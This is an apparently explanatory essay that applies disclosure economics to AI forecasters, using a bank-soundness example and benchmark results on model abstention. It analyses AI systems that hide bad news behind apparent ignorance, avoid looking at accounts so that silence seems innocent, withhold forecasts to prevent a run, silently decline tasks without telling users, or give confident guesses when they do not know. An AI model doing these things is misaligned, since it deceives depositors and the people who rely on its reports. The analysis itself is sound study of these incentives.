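Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their model on 19,060 yearly observations of firms that either did or didn't issue an earnings forecast. They measured everything relative to analysts' expectations, in standard deviations of actual earnings. The estimated cost of issuing a forecast averaged 1.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0. They assume costs are normally distributed, which implies that about a third are negative. A firm with a negative cost benefits from the act of speaking, so it will disclose some news that is worse than investors would infer from silence,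 though it may still withhold the very worst. They also assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its expected earnings. If the two are correlated, the data are consistent with a range of values.

### When a cost fails to silence anyone

Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can occur even when disclosure has a positive cost. In their model with a lowest value of 0, full disclosure can be an equilibrium whenever no sender's cost exceeds its value. A fixed cost of 0.1 fails this condition because it exceeds the value of any bank below 0.1.

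Suppose instead that speaking costs 40% of the bank's soundness. The average cost is 0.2, twice as high as before, yet every AI with a bank above 0 still speaks. If AIs below some threshold t were silent, the silence estimate would be t/2, but an AI at t would keep more than that, 0.6t, by speaking. At 60%, it would keep only 0.4t, so silence spreads to every AI. Full disclosure also remains an equilibrium at 60%, provided depositors treat any silence as a 0. Bertomeu and colleagues think silence is the more plausible outcome in such cases, because the senders who would benefit from a more favorable interpretation of silence could credibly propose one.

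Unraveling can also occur despite the cost of speaking when extremely bad outcomes are common enough. One of their examples uses a Laplace distribution, in which the average of all values below any threshold in the lower half is exactly 1 less than the threshold. However far unraveling has gone, the next sender still gains 1 by speaking, so speaking is worthwhile at any cost below 1. This can't happen on the bank's scale, which ends at 0, because the gain from speaking shrinks to nothing as the threshold approaches 0.

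*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, a second 2026 paper by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, assumes that investors receive a firm's report with random error. This error benefits a firm that is barely good enough to justify the cost of speaking, because investors may mistake it for a better one. If the cost and the typical error both equal one standard deviation of firm value, every firm speaks. Jiang's equation for the case without error, in *Communication games between managers and market*, implies that the same cost would keep about 68% of firms silent.

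An extreme version of the bank example shows why. Suppose depositors can tell that the AI has given a forecast but understand nothing of what it said. If AIs below t stay silent, depositors estimate (1 + t)/2 for those that speak and t/2 for those that don't. Speaking therefore raises the estimate by 0.5 whatever t is, so every AI speaks if the cost is below 0.5, and depositors learn nothing from the forecasts.

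In the paper's model, where firm values have no upper or lower limit, costs above a critical level produce two equilibria. In one, which resembles Verrecchia's, many firms are silent and disclosure falls as the cost rises. In the other, only firms with very bad news are silent, and disclosure rises with the cost. A firm needs a larger gain from speaking to justify a higher cost, and that gain grows as the silent group shrinks to the very worst firms. Silence can therefore be mildly or severely bad news at the same cost, depending on which equilibrium the audience expects. Bertomeu and colleagues find only one equilibrium when the friction is doubt about the firm's knowledge rather than a disclosure cost.

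### Forecasts from old information

The value of a forecast also depends on how recent its data are. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) considers forecasters who have all observed a changing truth exactly, but at different times. A forecaster can pay to certify how old its observation is. Those with fresh observations do so, while those with stale ones stay silent about the date. If observations can be arbitrarily old, any positive cost of certification rules out full disclosure.

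The benefit of having slightly fresher information shrinks as the information ages. Suppose a bank's soundness drifts back toward a long-run average, keeping 80% of its distance from that average each month, apart from random shocks. An AI with today's accounts has no uncertainty about the bank's soundness. One-month-old accounts leave it with 36% of the variance it would face with no accounts, three-month-old accounts with 74%, and four-month-old accounts with 83%. Proving that accounts are current rather than a month old is therefore worth much more than proving that they are three months old rather than four. An AI with very old accounts is hardly better informed than one with none, so staleness makes the difference between knowing and not knowing a matter of degree.

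Shrestha and colleagues also warn against treating agreement among forecasters as a sign of good information. Forecasts based on old data all move back toward the long-run average, so they can agree closely even when each forecaster is very uncertain. They call this "stale consensus". This consensus also weakens the incentive to certify a date, since a forecaster gains little from being slightly fresher than another stale one.

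### How prices behave after silence

The reason for silence matters to anyone who trades on it. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager who may disclose a firm's future cash flows to risk-averse investors who have some private information. Cash flows are normally distributed, so very good and very bad outcomes are both possible.

If investors know that the manager is informed and that disclosure is costly, silence rules out the best outcomes but leaves a long tail of bad ones. Investors want compensation for that risk, so the share price falls below expected cash flows on average, even after they have lowered their expectations. If disclosure is free but the manager may be ignorant, very good outcomes remain possible after silence. Selling the shares is then risky, and the price can exceed expected cash flows. Banerjee and colleagues suggest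 that this could explain why some studies find lower returns for firms that withhold earnings guidance, since investors may have overpaid for their shares.

When investors have more precise private information, managers disclose less if disclosure is costly, but more if investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything. They disclose more in the second case because well-informed investors are better at working out whether a silent manager knew something.

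Banerjee and colleagues think the circumstances sometimes reveal whether a firm is silent because disclosure is costly or because it has no information. A firm that blacks out part of a contract or leaves out the details of a patent has the information, so its silence suggests that disclosure would be costly. A firm with secure market power may have little to lose by disclosing, so its silence is more likely to mean that it doesn't know.

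## Does an AI forecaster's abstention meet the conditions for staying ambiguous?

Doubt about a sender's knowledge keeps its silence ambiguous only if senders who don't know the answer stay silent. A company with no earnings forecast has nothing to publish, but an AI language model can always produce a fluent forecast, even with no basis for one. If it usually does that when it doesn't know the answer, few of its silences come from ignorance, and depositors have more reason to suspect that a silent model is withholding what it knows.

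Suppose an ignorant AI abstains only a fraction a of the time and otherwise guesses. Depositors recognise the guesses as empty, because no evidence comes with them, and keep their estimate at 0.5. Only a × (1 − p) of all AIs are then both ignorant and silent, so the hiding ratio becomes

k = p/(a(1 − p)).

With p = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the silence estimate falls from 0.414 to 0.290 as k rises from 1 to 5. The table shows other cases, also calculated from the model.

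| Share of ignorant AIs that abstain (a) | Silence estimate, p = 0.5 | Silent AIs that are hiding, p = 0.5 | Silence estimate, p = 0.9 | Silent AIs that are hiding, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 29% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 42% | 0.187 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0.290 | 59% | 0.128 | 85% |
| 0.05 | 0.179 | 78% | 0.069 | 93% |

This adjustment assumes that an AI with bad news can't make an empty guess. If it can, AIs hiding bad news will switch from silence to guessing until both lead to the same estimate, which is again 0.414 at p = 0.5. The adjustment therefore fits best when the AI won't invent a figure and the operator can only block its answer.

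### How often models admit ignorance

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose per kilogram is stated but the dog's weight is not. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstention, and its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a medical set.

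Within the Llama family, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer.

These models are now old, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 later ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task can be done as asked, and the other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that makes going ahead wrong. A model gets credit for a pair only if it does the first task and declines the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

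Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5%, statistically tied with Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The 59.1% isn't an estimate of *a*, because the reason to decline some of those tasks is risk or ambiguity, not ignorance. In a further 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent held back without telling the user. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, but a depositor who got neither a forecast nor an explanation would call that silence.

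The reason for the ignorance also matters. Average scores were 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool and 28% when its sources conflicted. An AI that can't open a bank's accounts may therefore be much more likely to say it doesn't know than one that has opened two sets of accounts that disagree.

More capable models aren't reliably better at abstaining. In this benchmark, models that could do the first task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the second. Across model generations, Claude and Gemini improved at abstaining by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

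Training aimed at abstention may also help less than it seems to. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), its apparent advantage comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to withhold one. In the bank example, that would raise p but leave a unchanged, making silence more suspect. If half of ignorant AIs abstain, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the silence estimate from 0.366 to 0.296.

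*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises evidence that small models sometimes abstain even when they have enough information, while large ones tend to answer wrongly when they have too little. Mistaken abstentions add silences that aren't attempts to hide anything, which makes silence less damaging to any forecaster that abstains.

The most recent figures show that some models do abstain when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct. Subtracting that share from 1 gives a rough value for a, slightly too high because partly correct answers count as abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest share of wrong answers, 4%, so its a is about 0.96. At p = 0.5, that would put the silence estimate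 at 0.412, very close to the basic model's estimate. Greater accuracy still doesn't reliably go with abstaining when the answer is unknown. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly but isn't among the three with the lowest shares of wrong answers.

### Forecasting favours a number over silence

A model that can't recall a fact has to guess or say so, but a forecaster with no information about an event can still give a reasonable probability, such as the frequency of similar events.

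Training on the usual forecasting scores gives a model no obvious reason to learn to stay silent. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always says 50% will score 0.25. In the test set of *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), 28.5% of the questions resolved positively, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would score 0.204 without knowing anything about any individual question. The prompt for *AlphaBet* (2026), a system for training forecasting agents, also tells the agent to "commit to numbers that reflect your real uncertainty" and warns that reflexive hedging will count against it.

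An AI forecaster's probabilities may contain little information. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for a probability on each of 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. On events after the models' training, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened. The models saw only the question and couldn't search, so a forecaster with access to news might do much better.

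If an ignorant AI always gives a number, a is 0. Every silence then comes from an AI that knows something, and unraveling runs all the way to 0 even if most AIs are ignorant. *TimeSeek* (2026) suggests letting a forecaster choose between forecasting, searching first and deferring to the market price. A depositor who sees that the AI has deferred gets the market price and learns that the AI has added nothing to it. But an operator with bad news could tell its AI to defer too, so open deference wouldn't prove ignorance any more than silence does.

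*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on forecasts. Aggarwal gave 12 models questions with nearly even odds, such as whether a share would close higher ten trading days later. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. When they saw only the question, the models answered 6.5% of the time. Two past prices raised this to 14.8%, and a professional-looking panel of market indicators to 54.0%.

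If every response other than an answer counts as abstention, the panel cut a from 0.935 to 0.46. Both values are upper limits, because some models searched instead of declining. With p = 0.5, that drop would lower the silence estimate from 0.410 to 0.360, even though the panel contained almost nothing useful for predicting the price.

A related experiment tested whether the content of the panel mattered. Models answered 37.6% of the time with a genuine panel, 36.8% with a panel in which every figure was invented, and 24.5% with a short market summary. Answer rates differed widely between models. On further questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, two OpenAI models answered every time, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered.

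Most models could identify the questions as unanswerable. When Aggarwal prompted them to classify each question before acting, they labelled 90% of the questions irreducibly uncertain and answered only 0.4% of those. This one-paragraph instruction cut the answer rate on the share-price questions from 54.0% to 10.2%. An operator can therefore change *a* substantially with a prompt that depositors never see, and depositors who don't know *a* can't work out how suspicious a silence should make them.

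The study is a single-author preprint, and it counts failures strictly, treating any probability as a commitment, even 52%, which is a good forecast for a near coin toss. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the figure with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The strict count is still the relevant one for the meaning of silence, because an AI that gives a probability of 52% hasn't stayed silent.

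Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline to answer, using 540 artificial cases that mostly involved dice, coins and jars. Afterwards the model answered none of the original share-price questions. The training worked only when the response format left room for reasoning. In one run of a variant, the model answered all 48 unknowable questions. An operator that wants only a number for a dashboard could accidentally undo this kind of training.

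### Who would want to withhold a forecast?

If no informed AI ever hides anything, k is 0 and silence leaves the estimate at 0.5, however rarely ignorant AIs abstain. Whether someone wants to hide information depends on the model's training, the operator's policy, and possibly a wish to prevent harm.

A model trained on forecasting scores has no obvious incentive to withhold information. Its reward depends on its forecast and the outcome, so a correct prediction that a bank will fail gets the same reward as a correct prediction that it will survive. Such a model would probably behave as a candid sender, though it may have learned goals other than the ones its developers rewarded. If the operator reads the forecasts first and publishes only the favorable ones, the public isn't hearing from a candid sender, even if the model is candid.

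Operators' policies seem to explain some actual refusals. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, examined language models' daily predictions of how favourably voters would view candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Some models declined to give percentages, often citing uncertainty about the future or concern about influencing voters. Parikh and colleagues conjecture that these refusals reflect safeguards the models' providers deliberately put in place. They don't have the providers' policies to confirm this, and a model's stated reason for refusing doesn't establish whether it had a forecast to give.

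A policy adopted before anyone knows the answer produces innocent silence. Suppose an operator blocks a random fifth of all questions about banks, for legal reasons unrelated to the answers, and depositors can't tell which silences come from the policy. With p = 0.9 and every ignorant AI abstaining, the silence estimate rises from 0.240 to 0.346. If only a fifth of ignorant AIs abstain, it rises from 0.128 to 0.325. The estimate rises in both cases because the blocked questions add innocent silences to those from ignorant AIs. If depositors know that the operator blocks every question about banks, they learn nothing from silence.

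This only works if the policy is unrelated to the answer. In the election data, Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict favourability for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. Nothing suggests it was withholding bad news about Harris, and Parikh and colleagues mention the wording of the prompt as one possible cause. But an audience that sees a number for Trump and a refusal for Harris has a reason to wonder about the refusal that it wouldn't have if the model had refused for both.

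An AI might also withhold a gloomy forecast to avoid causing a bank run, which the previous section treated as a harm of speaking. Silence from such an AI is hardly less damaging, even though the AI means depositors well. Suppose informed AIs don't care about the operator's income but withhold every value below 0.2 to prevent a run. At p = 0.9, the silence estimate is 0.243, compared with 0.240 when every informed AI wants the estimate as high as possible.

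Silence meant to prevent the run may not prevent it either. If depositors run whenever their estimate is below 0.2, protective silence works only while k is below 15. When every ignorant AI abstains, k stays below 15 until p reaches 0.94. When only a fifth of them abstain, k reaches 15 at p = 0.75, and at p = 0.9 silence lowers the estimate to 0.14 and starts the run. Protective silence therefore depends on other AIs abstaining when they are ignorant.

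### When the AI knows less about weak banks

An AI may well be ignorant more often when a bank is weak, contrary to what the basic model assumes. For instance, a troubled bank could publish its accounts late, leaving an AI with less information.

Suppose the AI is ignorant 60% of the time when the bank is in the lower half of the scale and 20% of the time otherwise. If it reports everything it knows and abstains whenever it is ignorant, three silent banks in four are in the lower half, where the average is 0.25. The other quarter average 0.75. The silence estimate is

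0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375,

with nobody hiding anything.

If informed AIs do hide bad news, the estimate falls further, to 0.323. It would be 0.387 if the same overall share of AIs, 40%, were ignorant but their ignorance were unrelated to the bank's condition. Silence is worse news when ignorance is concentrated among weak banks, but it is less likely to be strategic, since 24% of the silent AIs are hiding something, compared with 37%.

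An observer who overlooked this connection would accuse too many AIs of hiding bad news. The basic model, given an estimate of 0.323, implies that 52% of silent AIs are hiding it, more than twice the true share. An observer can't tell how much anyone is hiding just from how far silence lowers an estimate.

Models' guessing may offset some of this. Agents were worst at abstaining when evidence conflicted, and weak banks might generate conflicting evidence. Suppose ignorant AIs in this example abstained only a third of the time for banks in the lower half but every time for the others. One AI in five would then be silent out of ignorance in each half, and if no AI hid what it knew, silence would leave the estimate at 0.5. No benchmark described here measures whether models' ignorance depends on how good the news is, so even the direction of the error is uncertain for a real forecaster.

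### What can replace proof

It was easy to imagine verifiable disclosure when the AI could show depositors audited accounts. A forecast such as "The bank has a 10% chance of failing this year" is harder to prove, because the bank will either fail or survive, and both outcomes are compatible with 10%.

The AI can prove part of such a forecast by citing accounts and loan records that depositors can check, but it can't prove that it weighed them correctly or left nothing out. The documents also have to be genuine, and Aggarwal's invented panels show that a model may act on false figures as readily as on true ones.

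The model treats an informed AI without proof as ignorant, so p is the chance that the AI both knows the answer and can prove it. If it knows the answer 90% of the time but can prove only half of what it knows, p is 0.45, and the silence estimate is 0.426 instead of 0.240. Silence is less damaging when forecasts are hard to prove, but only because speaking is also less useful.

Scoring forecasts after the event can replace some of the missing proof. If an AI believes the probability is q but states r, its expected Brier score gets worse by (r − q)². Overstating a probability by 0.4 worsens the expected score by 0.16, but overstating it by 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01. Scoring therefore discourages large distortions much more than small ones, but only if the sender cares about its record. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a public benchmark for forecasting agents, argues that no agent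 can be trusted or sold without a track record that others can verify independently.

Such a record takes longer to build than depositors asking about one bank this year can wait. In the Polymarket test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.186 on 1,502 questions, with a margin of error of about 0.01. On 100 questions the margin would be nearly 0.04, which is larger than any Claude model's advantage over the constant forecast.

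Comparing only averages could also mislead someone checking the forecasts. In Aggarwal's share-price experiment, the models' stated probabilities averaged 49.1%, and the events happened 50.6% of the time. But events to which the models gave a probability between 55% and 65% happened only 35.3% of the time.

The main limit of scoring is that it covers only published forecasts. An operator can build an excellent record by withholding every forecast it is unsure of or would rather not publish. Researchers therefore describe a predictor that may decline to answer by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, as well as by its errors on those cases. Scoring can make the published forecasts more trustworthy, but it doesn't show why the others are missing.

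### When no published forecast would come true

An AI may also know everything relevant and still have no accurate forecast to publish, because people will react to any number it publishes in a way that makes that number wrong. Aggarwal studied a different kind of unpredictability, in which a correct forecast exists, such as 50% for a coin toss.

Suppose the question is whether a bank will fail this year, so a high number is now bad news. Without help, the bank fails with probability x. A regulator rescues it if the published probability is 0.5 or more, and a rescue cuts the risk to x/4. If x is 0.8, publishing 0.5 or more triggers a rescue and lowers the risk to 0.2, while publishing anything below 0.5 leaves the risk at 0.8, so no number the AI could publish matches the true risk.

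A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In this example, one exists when x is below 0.5, because the AI can publish x and the regulator will stay out, but none exists when x is 0.5 or more. A candid AI that always knows x, and publishes only forecasts that will be correct, therefore stays silent exactly when the bank would probably fail without help. Its silence is bad news about the bank even though the AI isn't trying to hide anything. If all values of x are equally likely, the banks it stays silent about have an average failure risk of 0.75 without a rescue.

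A regulator who works this out will treat silence as a reason for a rescue, so silence has the same effect as the warning the AI couldn't publish. This holds even when the AI may not know x. If it knows x half the time and abstains whenever it doesn't, two thirds of its silences come from ignorance, but the average risk after silence is 0.583, which is still above 0.5.

This kind of silence also shows that people would respond to the forecast, that their response would work against it, and that the response changes abruptly at some point. Without the abrupt change, a self-consistent forecast would exist, because if the true probability responds to the published one without jumps, the two are equal for at least one number. Suppose the chance of a rescue rises steadily from 0 when the published risk is 0.4 to 1 when it is 0.6. For the bank with x = 0.8, the AI can now publish 0.5. That gives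 an even chance of a rescue, so the true risk is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is also 0.5.

By contrast, a forecast that could start a bank run can make itself true. If depositors will run after a prediction of failure and stay after a prediction of survival, either prediction can come true if the AI makes it. The AI then has two accurate forecasts to choose from, so if it stays silent, it is more likely trying to avoid harm than lacking anything accurate to say.

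Even when no single forecast is self-consistent, the AI can usually give two conditional ones. For example, "an 80% risk without a rescue and 20% with one" stays correct whatever the regulator does. The lack of a self-consistent forecast is therefore a good explanation for silence only when the AI had to answer with a single number.

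## Can the audience find out whether the forecaster knew?

In the basic model, nobody can prove ignorance. If some ignorant AIs can, they will do so to bring depositors' estimate back up to 0.5. The AIs that stay silent are then either ignorant without proof or hiding something.

Suppose p = 0.9 and half the ignorant AIs can prove their ignorance. The hiding ratio doubles from 9 to 18, and the silence estimate falls from 0.240 to 0.187. The estimate falls to 0.095 if 90% can prove it, and to 0.032 if 99% can. If all of them can, unraveling is complete and the estimate is 0, as it was when every AI was informed. Each ignorant AI that proves its ignorance therefore lowers the estimate for those that can't. When the hiding ratio k is high, the silence estimate is roughly 1/√k, so halving it requires about three quarters fewer ignorant AIs without proof.

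### Proving knowledge is easier than proving ignorance

Suppose an AI can also prove that it has read the bank's accounts without revealing what they show, say with a receipt from the bank's server. In the bank example, the silence estimate stays at 0.240. An AI with good news doesn't need a receipt, because it can prove the value itself. An AI with bad news won't show one, because depositors who know it has read the accounts will treat its refusal to give a figure as a 0.

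A receipt could matter more when the value itself can't be proved. *Strategic Transmission of Costly Information* (Austen-Smith, 1994) considers such a case. According to *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), the sender in that model secretly learns either the exact value or nothing, and can prove that she is informed. But a receipt alone doesn't help an operator who always wants the highest estimate, because AIs would show the same receipt whether their banks were weak or strong.

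If depositors could look up the receipts themselves, an AI that had read the accounts could no longer pass for ignorant. But the lack of a receipt wouldn't prove ignorance, because the AI might have learned the same facts from a web search, its training data or the operator. To prove it didn't know, depositors would have to rule out every way it could have found out.

An audience can sometimes be better off not knowing whether the sender is informed. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows this for senders whose claims nobody can check.

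### Choosing not to know

An operator can often decide whether its AI looks at the accounts, and depositors may not see that decision. Suppose looking costs the operator L, in units of the depositors' estimate, and the AI can prove whatever it finds. If silence earns an estimate of s, an AI that looks can publish any value above s and stay silent otherwise, which raises the estimate by (1 − s)²/2 on average.

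If depositors believe the AI never looks, s is 0.5 and looking is worth 0.125. If L is below 0.125, the operator will have the AI look secretly, and depositors should expect this. If they believe the AI always looks, s is 0 and looking is worth 0.5. When L is between 0.125 and 0.5, either belief is self-fulfilling. The AI's silence does no harm if depositors assume it hasn't looked, but if they suspect it has, their suspicion gives the operator a reason to look. Their estimates average 0.5 either way, so the suspicion leaves the operator worse off by L.

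"We didn't look" is therefore a believable excuse only if looking would have been expensive. It isn't believable for an AI that can download public accounts in seconds. If depositors could see whether the AI had looked, the operator wouldn't pay for it to look, and silence would leave the estimate at 0.5.

The sender in Escudé's model can learn secretly and for free, and it chooses how much to learn. If the sender could prove something better than the receiver's starting estimate, the receiver assumes the worst that each message allows and ends up knowing exactly what the sender found. The sender can still gain by learning less.

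Suppose a bank is equally likely to be sound or failing, and depositors withdraw their money unless they think it is at least 80% likely to be sound. If the AI learns the truth and reports it, the bank keeps its deposits half the time. Suppose the AI instead runs a test that every sound bank and a quarter of failing banks pass. A bank that passes is exactly 80% likely to be sound, so the 62.5% of banks that pass keep their deposits. The AI hides nothing it found, yet in one case in eight depositors leave their money in a failing bank. Escudé finds that the receiver (here, the depositors) does best when only conclusive proof of the best outcome counts as evidence, because the sender (the AI) then learns the whole truth and reveals it.

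Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, adds the possibility that the test produces no evidence, which lets a sender with bad results claim it has no evidence. If the test is unreliable enough, the sender chooses a simple pass/fail version. As reliability improves, the sender raises the pass mark if the receiver can see which test it chose, but lowers the mark if the choice is secret. The sender lowers it to make a pass more likely, because a more reliable test makes the receiver more suspicious of silence.

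Shishkin also describes a result by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) that applies to the bank example. When the sender cares only about the average estimate, there is always an equilibrium with a simple test of this kind. With p = 0.9, the AI needs to learn only whether the bank is above 0.240. Banks that fail the test average 0.12, and the silence estimate is still 0.240. An operator who intends to withhold bad news has no reason to find out how bad it is, so a silent AI may have no figure for a bank and still know that the bank is weak.

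### When news arrives from elsewhere

Jung and Kwon noted that investors can discover that a manager had been withholding information. This can happen when they learn bad news from another source and the manager then discloses that things aren't as bad as they feared.

In the example of 1,000 AIs with p = 0.9, suppose a regulator unexpectedly announces which banks are below 0.2. There are 200 of them, and their AIs have all been silent, 180 because they were hiding the value and 20 because they didn't know it. Depositors cut their estimate for these banks to 0.1, so an AI that knows its bank is at 0.15 now gains by saying so. The range of possible values is a fifth as wide as before and the hiding ratio is still 9, so the threshold also falls to a fifth, from 0.240 to 0.048. About 137 of the 180 now speak, and each shows that its earlier silence was strategic, unless it has only just learned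 the value.

Good news doesn't prompt any silent AI to speak. If the regulator announces that a bank is above 0.5 and its AI is still silent, the AI must be uninformed, because an informed one would already have spoken. Depositors then estimate the bank at 0.75.

An AI that expects news may also wait for it before speaking. Suppose an AI that stays silent gets 0.24 today, and a report due next week will change that to 0.40 or 0.08 with equal probability. An AI that knows its bank is at 0.3 could speak now and get 0.3. If it waits, it gets 0.06 less for one week. After the report, it can stay silent and get 0.40 if the news is good, or disclose its 0.3 if the news is bad, for an average of 0.35.

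*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models this option to wait. In the model, bad market news triggers immediate disclosure and good news slows it, so negative announcements cluster. This happens only if firms could have disclosed before the outside news arrived. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Acharya adds that firms can go through an "information blackout" before public news, when they volunteer nothing. Silence just before a scheduled announcement should therefore be a weaker sign of bad news than silence at other times, because some fairly good banks are waiting too.

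Real announcements sometimes come in groups. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) cites the banks that reported defaults on their Third World loans after Citibank had reported its own. Grouping alone doesn't prove that the later banks had been hiding anything, because Citibank's report may have prompted them to examine their loans.

The regulator's news was always true, but Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, consider news that may be false, such as a rumour on social media. If the manager is informed, the news gives the true value with some probability and is otherwise noise. If the manager knows nothing, there is nothing to leak, so the news is always noise. The manager decides whether to speak before seeing the news.

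A single threshold no longer works. Suppose every informed AI above 0.3 spoke. A rumour that a silent AI's bank was at 0.35 would then have to be false, because an informed AI would have disclosed that value and an ignorant one can't be the source of a true rumour. But a false rumour makes it more likely that the AI is ignorant, which raises the depositors' estimate, so an informed AI just above 0.3 would benefit by staying silent. In equilibrium there are two thresholds. Informed AIs below the lower one never speak, those above the upper one always do, and between them the chance of speaking rises with the value.

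For the bank example with p = 0.9 and rumours that are true half the time when the AI is informed, the thresholds from Frenkel and colleagues' equations are about 0.277 and 0.284. The zone between them is tiny, but silence changes more: 28% of informed AIs now stay silent, compared with 24% when there are no rumours. If rumours about informed AIs' banks were always true, the two thresholds would merge at 0.5. Depositors may still know more overall, since they also have the rumours.

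This result depends on news being more accurate when the manager is informed. Frenkel and colleagues find that there are still two thresholds if true news sometimes reaches the market when the manager is uninformed, as long as this isn't too common. If the accuracy of the news is unrelated to what the manager knows, there is again only one threshold.

### Asking more than one forecaster

Depositors could also consult a second AI. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study senders with separate evidence about the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a bank will survive. A second sender makes the first more forthcoming only if hiding information is costly. If speaking is costly, the second sender makes the first less forthcoming, and if neither is costly, the first behaves as it would alone.

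Suppose an informed AI faces an expected fine of 0.1 for staying silent. It thinks survival is 30% likely and knows that its silence would leave depositors with an estimate of 40%. The gain of 0.1 just covers the expected fine, so the AI is barely willing to stay silent. If there is also a second AI with its own evidence, the first AI expects that evidence to lower the depositors' estimate toward 30% on average, because it believes 30% is right. The first AI then speaks because the expected gain from silence no longer covers the fine.

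If there is no fine but speaking costs 0.1, an AI at the threshold for speaking might think survival is 30% likely when silence would leave depositors at 20%. It expects the second AI's evidence to move them toward 30% anyway, so it has a reason to stay silent and avoid the cost. When speaking and silence are both free, the AI at the threshold agrees with the depositors' estimate after silence, so it doesn't expect the second AI's evidence to move that estimate up or down.

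Consulting a second sender can even make the audience's estimate less accurate. In an example by Kartik and colleagues, each sender has an 80% chance of being informed, and speaking reduces a sender's payoff by 0.36. The audience's average squared error is 0.1864 with one sender and 0.19 with two, even though the two senders want opposite things. A lone sender discloses the two signals most favorable to it out of four possible signals, while each of two senders discloses only its most favorable one.

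If the AIs have instead read the same accounts, two with the same interests act like a single AI that is informed whenever either of them is. If each independently has a 0.9 chance of knowing the value, the chance that at least one knows it is 0.99, and silence from both lowers the estimate to 0.091. But models trained on similar data and given similar search tools may well be ignorant about the same banks. If each AI is ignorant half the time when the other is, both are ignorant in 5% of cases and the estimate is 0.183. If they are always ignorant together, the estimate is 0.240, the same as with one AI.

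If the second AI works for somebody who has bet against the bank, each AI discloses less than it would alone. Kartik and colleagues prove this for two opposed senders with the same evidence. With p = 0.9 for both, the bank's AI now withholds everything below 0.5, and its opponent withholds everything above. Both are silent 10% of the time, as often as two independently informed AIs on the same side, but their silence leaves the estimate at 0.5 because any news they withhold is equally likely to be good or bad.

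Comparing AIs can also show whether a particular silence was strategic. Suppose a similar AI with no stake in the bank gives a verified answer, and this makes it 90% likely that the silent AI knew the answer too. If the answer is 0.1, which the operator would want to hide, the silent AI would have kept quiet whether it knew or not, so there is a 90% chance that it was hiding the answer. If the answer is 0.8, an AI that knew would have spoken, so the silent one must not have known.

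### Checking the model itself

Depositors can ask an AI the same question many times in fresh conversations, none of which it remembers, whereas repeated questioning rarely works on a company manager. If an ignorant AI abstains half the time and otherwise makes an empty guess, it has only a one in eight chance of being silent three times running. An AI whose operator has blocked the answer will be silent every time. With p = 0.5, the silence estimate falls from 0.366 after one silence to 0.250 after three. Repetition reveals less about models that are better at admitting ignorance. For an AI that abstains 96% of the time when it doesn't know, the estimate falls only from 0.412 after one silence to 0.407 after three.

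The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but a model may refuse the same wording for the same reason every time, so rewording the question is a better test than repeating it. Any answers the model does give are also evidence of whether it knows. Guesses should vary, whereas a model that knows the value should repeat it, although a model with a fixed false belief would be just as consistent.

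The audience can sometimes use linked questions to work out a value the AI won't state, which proves that the AI knew it. If the AI says that its forecasts for three banks average 0.5 and that two of them are 0.7, the third must be 0.1. To prevent this, the operator has to block the related questions too, including some whose answers it would like to publish. But if the AI refuses all of them, the audience can't tell whether it is withholding forecasts or knows nothing about any of the banks.

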